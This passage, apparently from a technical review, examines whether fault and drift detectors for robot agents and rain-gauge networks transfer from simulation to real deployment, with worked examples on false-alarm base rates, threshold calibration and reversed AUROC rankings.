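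The resetting monitor does worse than the frozen monitor in every simulation, but on the real arms it does slightly better in one case and is identical in the other three, because its drift test never fired. The test needs a reference of 30 runs, and the real sequences had only 15 before the switch, while each simulated sequence began with 200 normal episodes. A detector that works only after a long normal period can look much more practical in simulation than it is.

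These results do not isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality. The simulated changes include dimmer light, a shifted camera and worn grippers, while the real recordings contain only switches of task or policy version. Each task has its own trained model, so a switch also changes the internal features that the monitor reads, whereas reinforcement-learning benchmarks keep the policy frozen. The frozen monitor's poor performance may come as much from this change in features as from anything new in the robot's surroundings.

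The simulated tests also include a novelty detector, which measures each observation's Mahalanobis distance from those in successful warm-up episodes. It was the best of six monitors on the kitchen tasks, with an AUROC of 0.805, but the second worst on the ten long tasks, with 0.663. The main comparison on real arms does not include it.

The real runs are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Each sequence had only five runs for setting the threshold, and only successful runs can contain a false alarm about failure. If all five succeeded and the threshold were their highest score, a new successful run would have a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of exceeding it. Lowering that chance to 10% would require at least nine successful runs. Jadhav and colleagues therefore set the real threshold for a false-alarm rate of 50% and report no measured rate on the real arms.

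### When changed episodes are rare

Even if a detector performed as well in deployment as in a benchmark, most of its alarms could be false. In many benchmarks every test episode contains a perturbation, while a deployed agent may go through hundreds of ordinary episodes between changes.

Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a real change. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of the changed episodes and in 5% of the ordinary ones. Over 100,000 episodes, the expected results are:

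| | Episodes | With an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 2%) are true, so the operator would have to investigate about 54 alarms to find one real change. If half of the episodes had contained a change, 95% of the same detector's alarms would have been true.

Even if the detector caught all 100 changed episodes, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% of ordinary episodes would raise that share to 49%.

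If a change persists, the operator can also wait for alarms in several episodes. Suppose that one in 1,000 groups of three consecutive episodes contains a persistent change and that alarms are independent. The detector would raise alarms in all three episodes in 86% of the changed groups and 0.0125% of the ordinary ones, so about 87% of these triple alarms would be true. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A new but harmless floor surface could cause a false alarm in every episode until someone recalibrated the detector.

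The meaning of a reported false-alarm rate also depends on how rare changes are. A researcher might define the rate as the share of alarms that are false, as Tematelewo does for the existing rain-gauge detectors. Suppose a detector flags 95% of blocked gauges and 5% of working ones. If 20% of the gauges are blocked, 17% of its alarms are false, but if only 5% are blocked, half of its alarms are false. TAHMO has had fault levels across this range, so the same detector could meet a 20% limit in one period and far exceed it in another.

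For the new detectors, Tematelewo's formula instead divides the false alarms by the number of stations that never had a fault. With eight blocked gauges among 81, a 20% limit allows two false alarms under the first definition but 14 under the second. In the clustered tests, the detectors included in both sets of experiments have identical delays, so both sets probably used the same definition despite the different formulas.

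### Which conclusions could carry over

Of a detector's results on injected perturbations, its failures are the most likely to recur on real changes, at least when they follow from the information it uses. CMM cannot use a station outside its five chosen neighbours, whether the gauges were blocked by a real sandstorm or in simulation. A density detector that uses only the current observation is similarly limited when a delay is recorded rather than injected.

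This reasoning holds only if the real fault leaves the same evidence as the injected one. A live delay, for example, could make the lander swing, which a density detector might flag. A sticking joint might also heat up or vibrate, which a detector with suitable sensors could detect. A miss in a benchmark is therefore good evidence that a detector will miss that form of the fault, but not that it will miss other forms with the same name.

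Successful detection is weaker evidence, because it may depend on the simulator having little ordinary variation. Suppose detectors A and B both have Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 on unperturbed steps in a simulator. A fault raises A's score by 3 and B's by 2. In deployment, different floors and loads double the standard deviation of A's scores but leave B's unchanged. The last two columns show the share of perturbed steps detected when the threshold allows alarms on 1% of unperturbed steps.

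| Detector | AUROC in simulator | AUROC in deployment | Detected in simulator | Detected in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.86 | 75% | 20% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 37% | 37% |

The fault has the same effect on the scores in both places, yet the ranking reverses. Keeping A's threshold from the simulator would also raise A's false alarm rate on clean steps from 1% to 12%.

Rankings are more likely to hold when the difference between detectors has a known cause that also exists in deployment. A detector that compares each command with its result should still detect motor faults better than one that never receives the command, if its predictions stay accurate on the real robot. There is less reason to expect a small lead to last, since even in simulation, whether PEDM or DEXTER ranked higher depended on the severity of the perturbation.

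Operators can check a detector's benchmark false-alarm rate without waiting for a real fault. They can set the alarm threshold on separate data, then run the detector on the agent's ordinary episodes and count the false alarms. About 3,000 independent episodes without a false alarm would give 95% confidence that fewer than one ordinary episode in 1,000 triggers one. This would not measure how many real faults the detector catches, but it could rule out a detector that would interrupt the agent too often to be useful.
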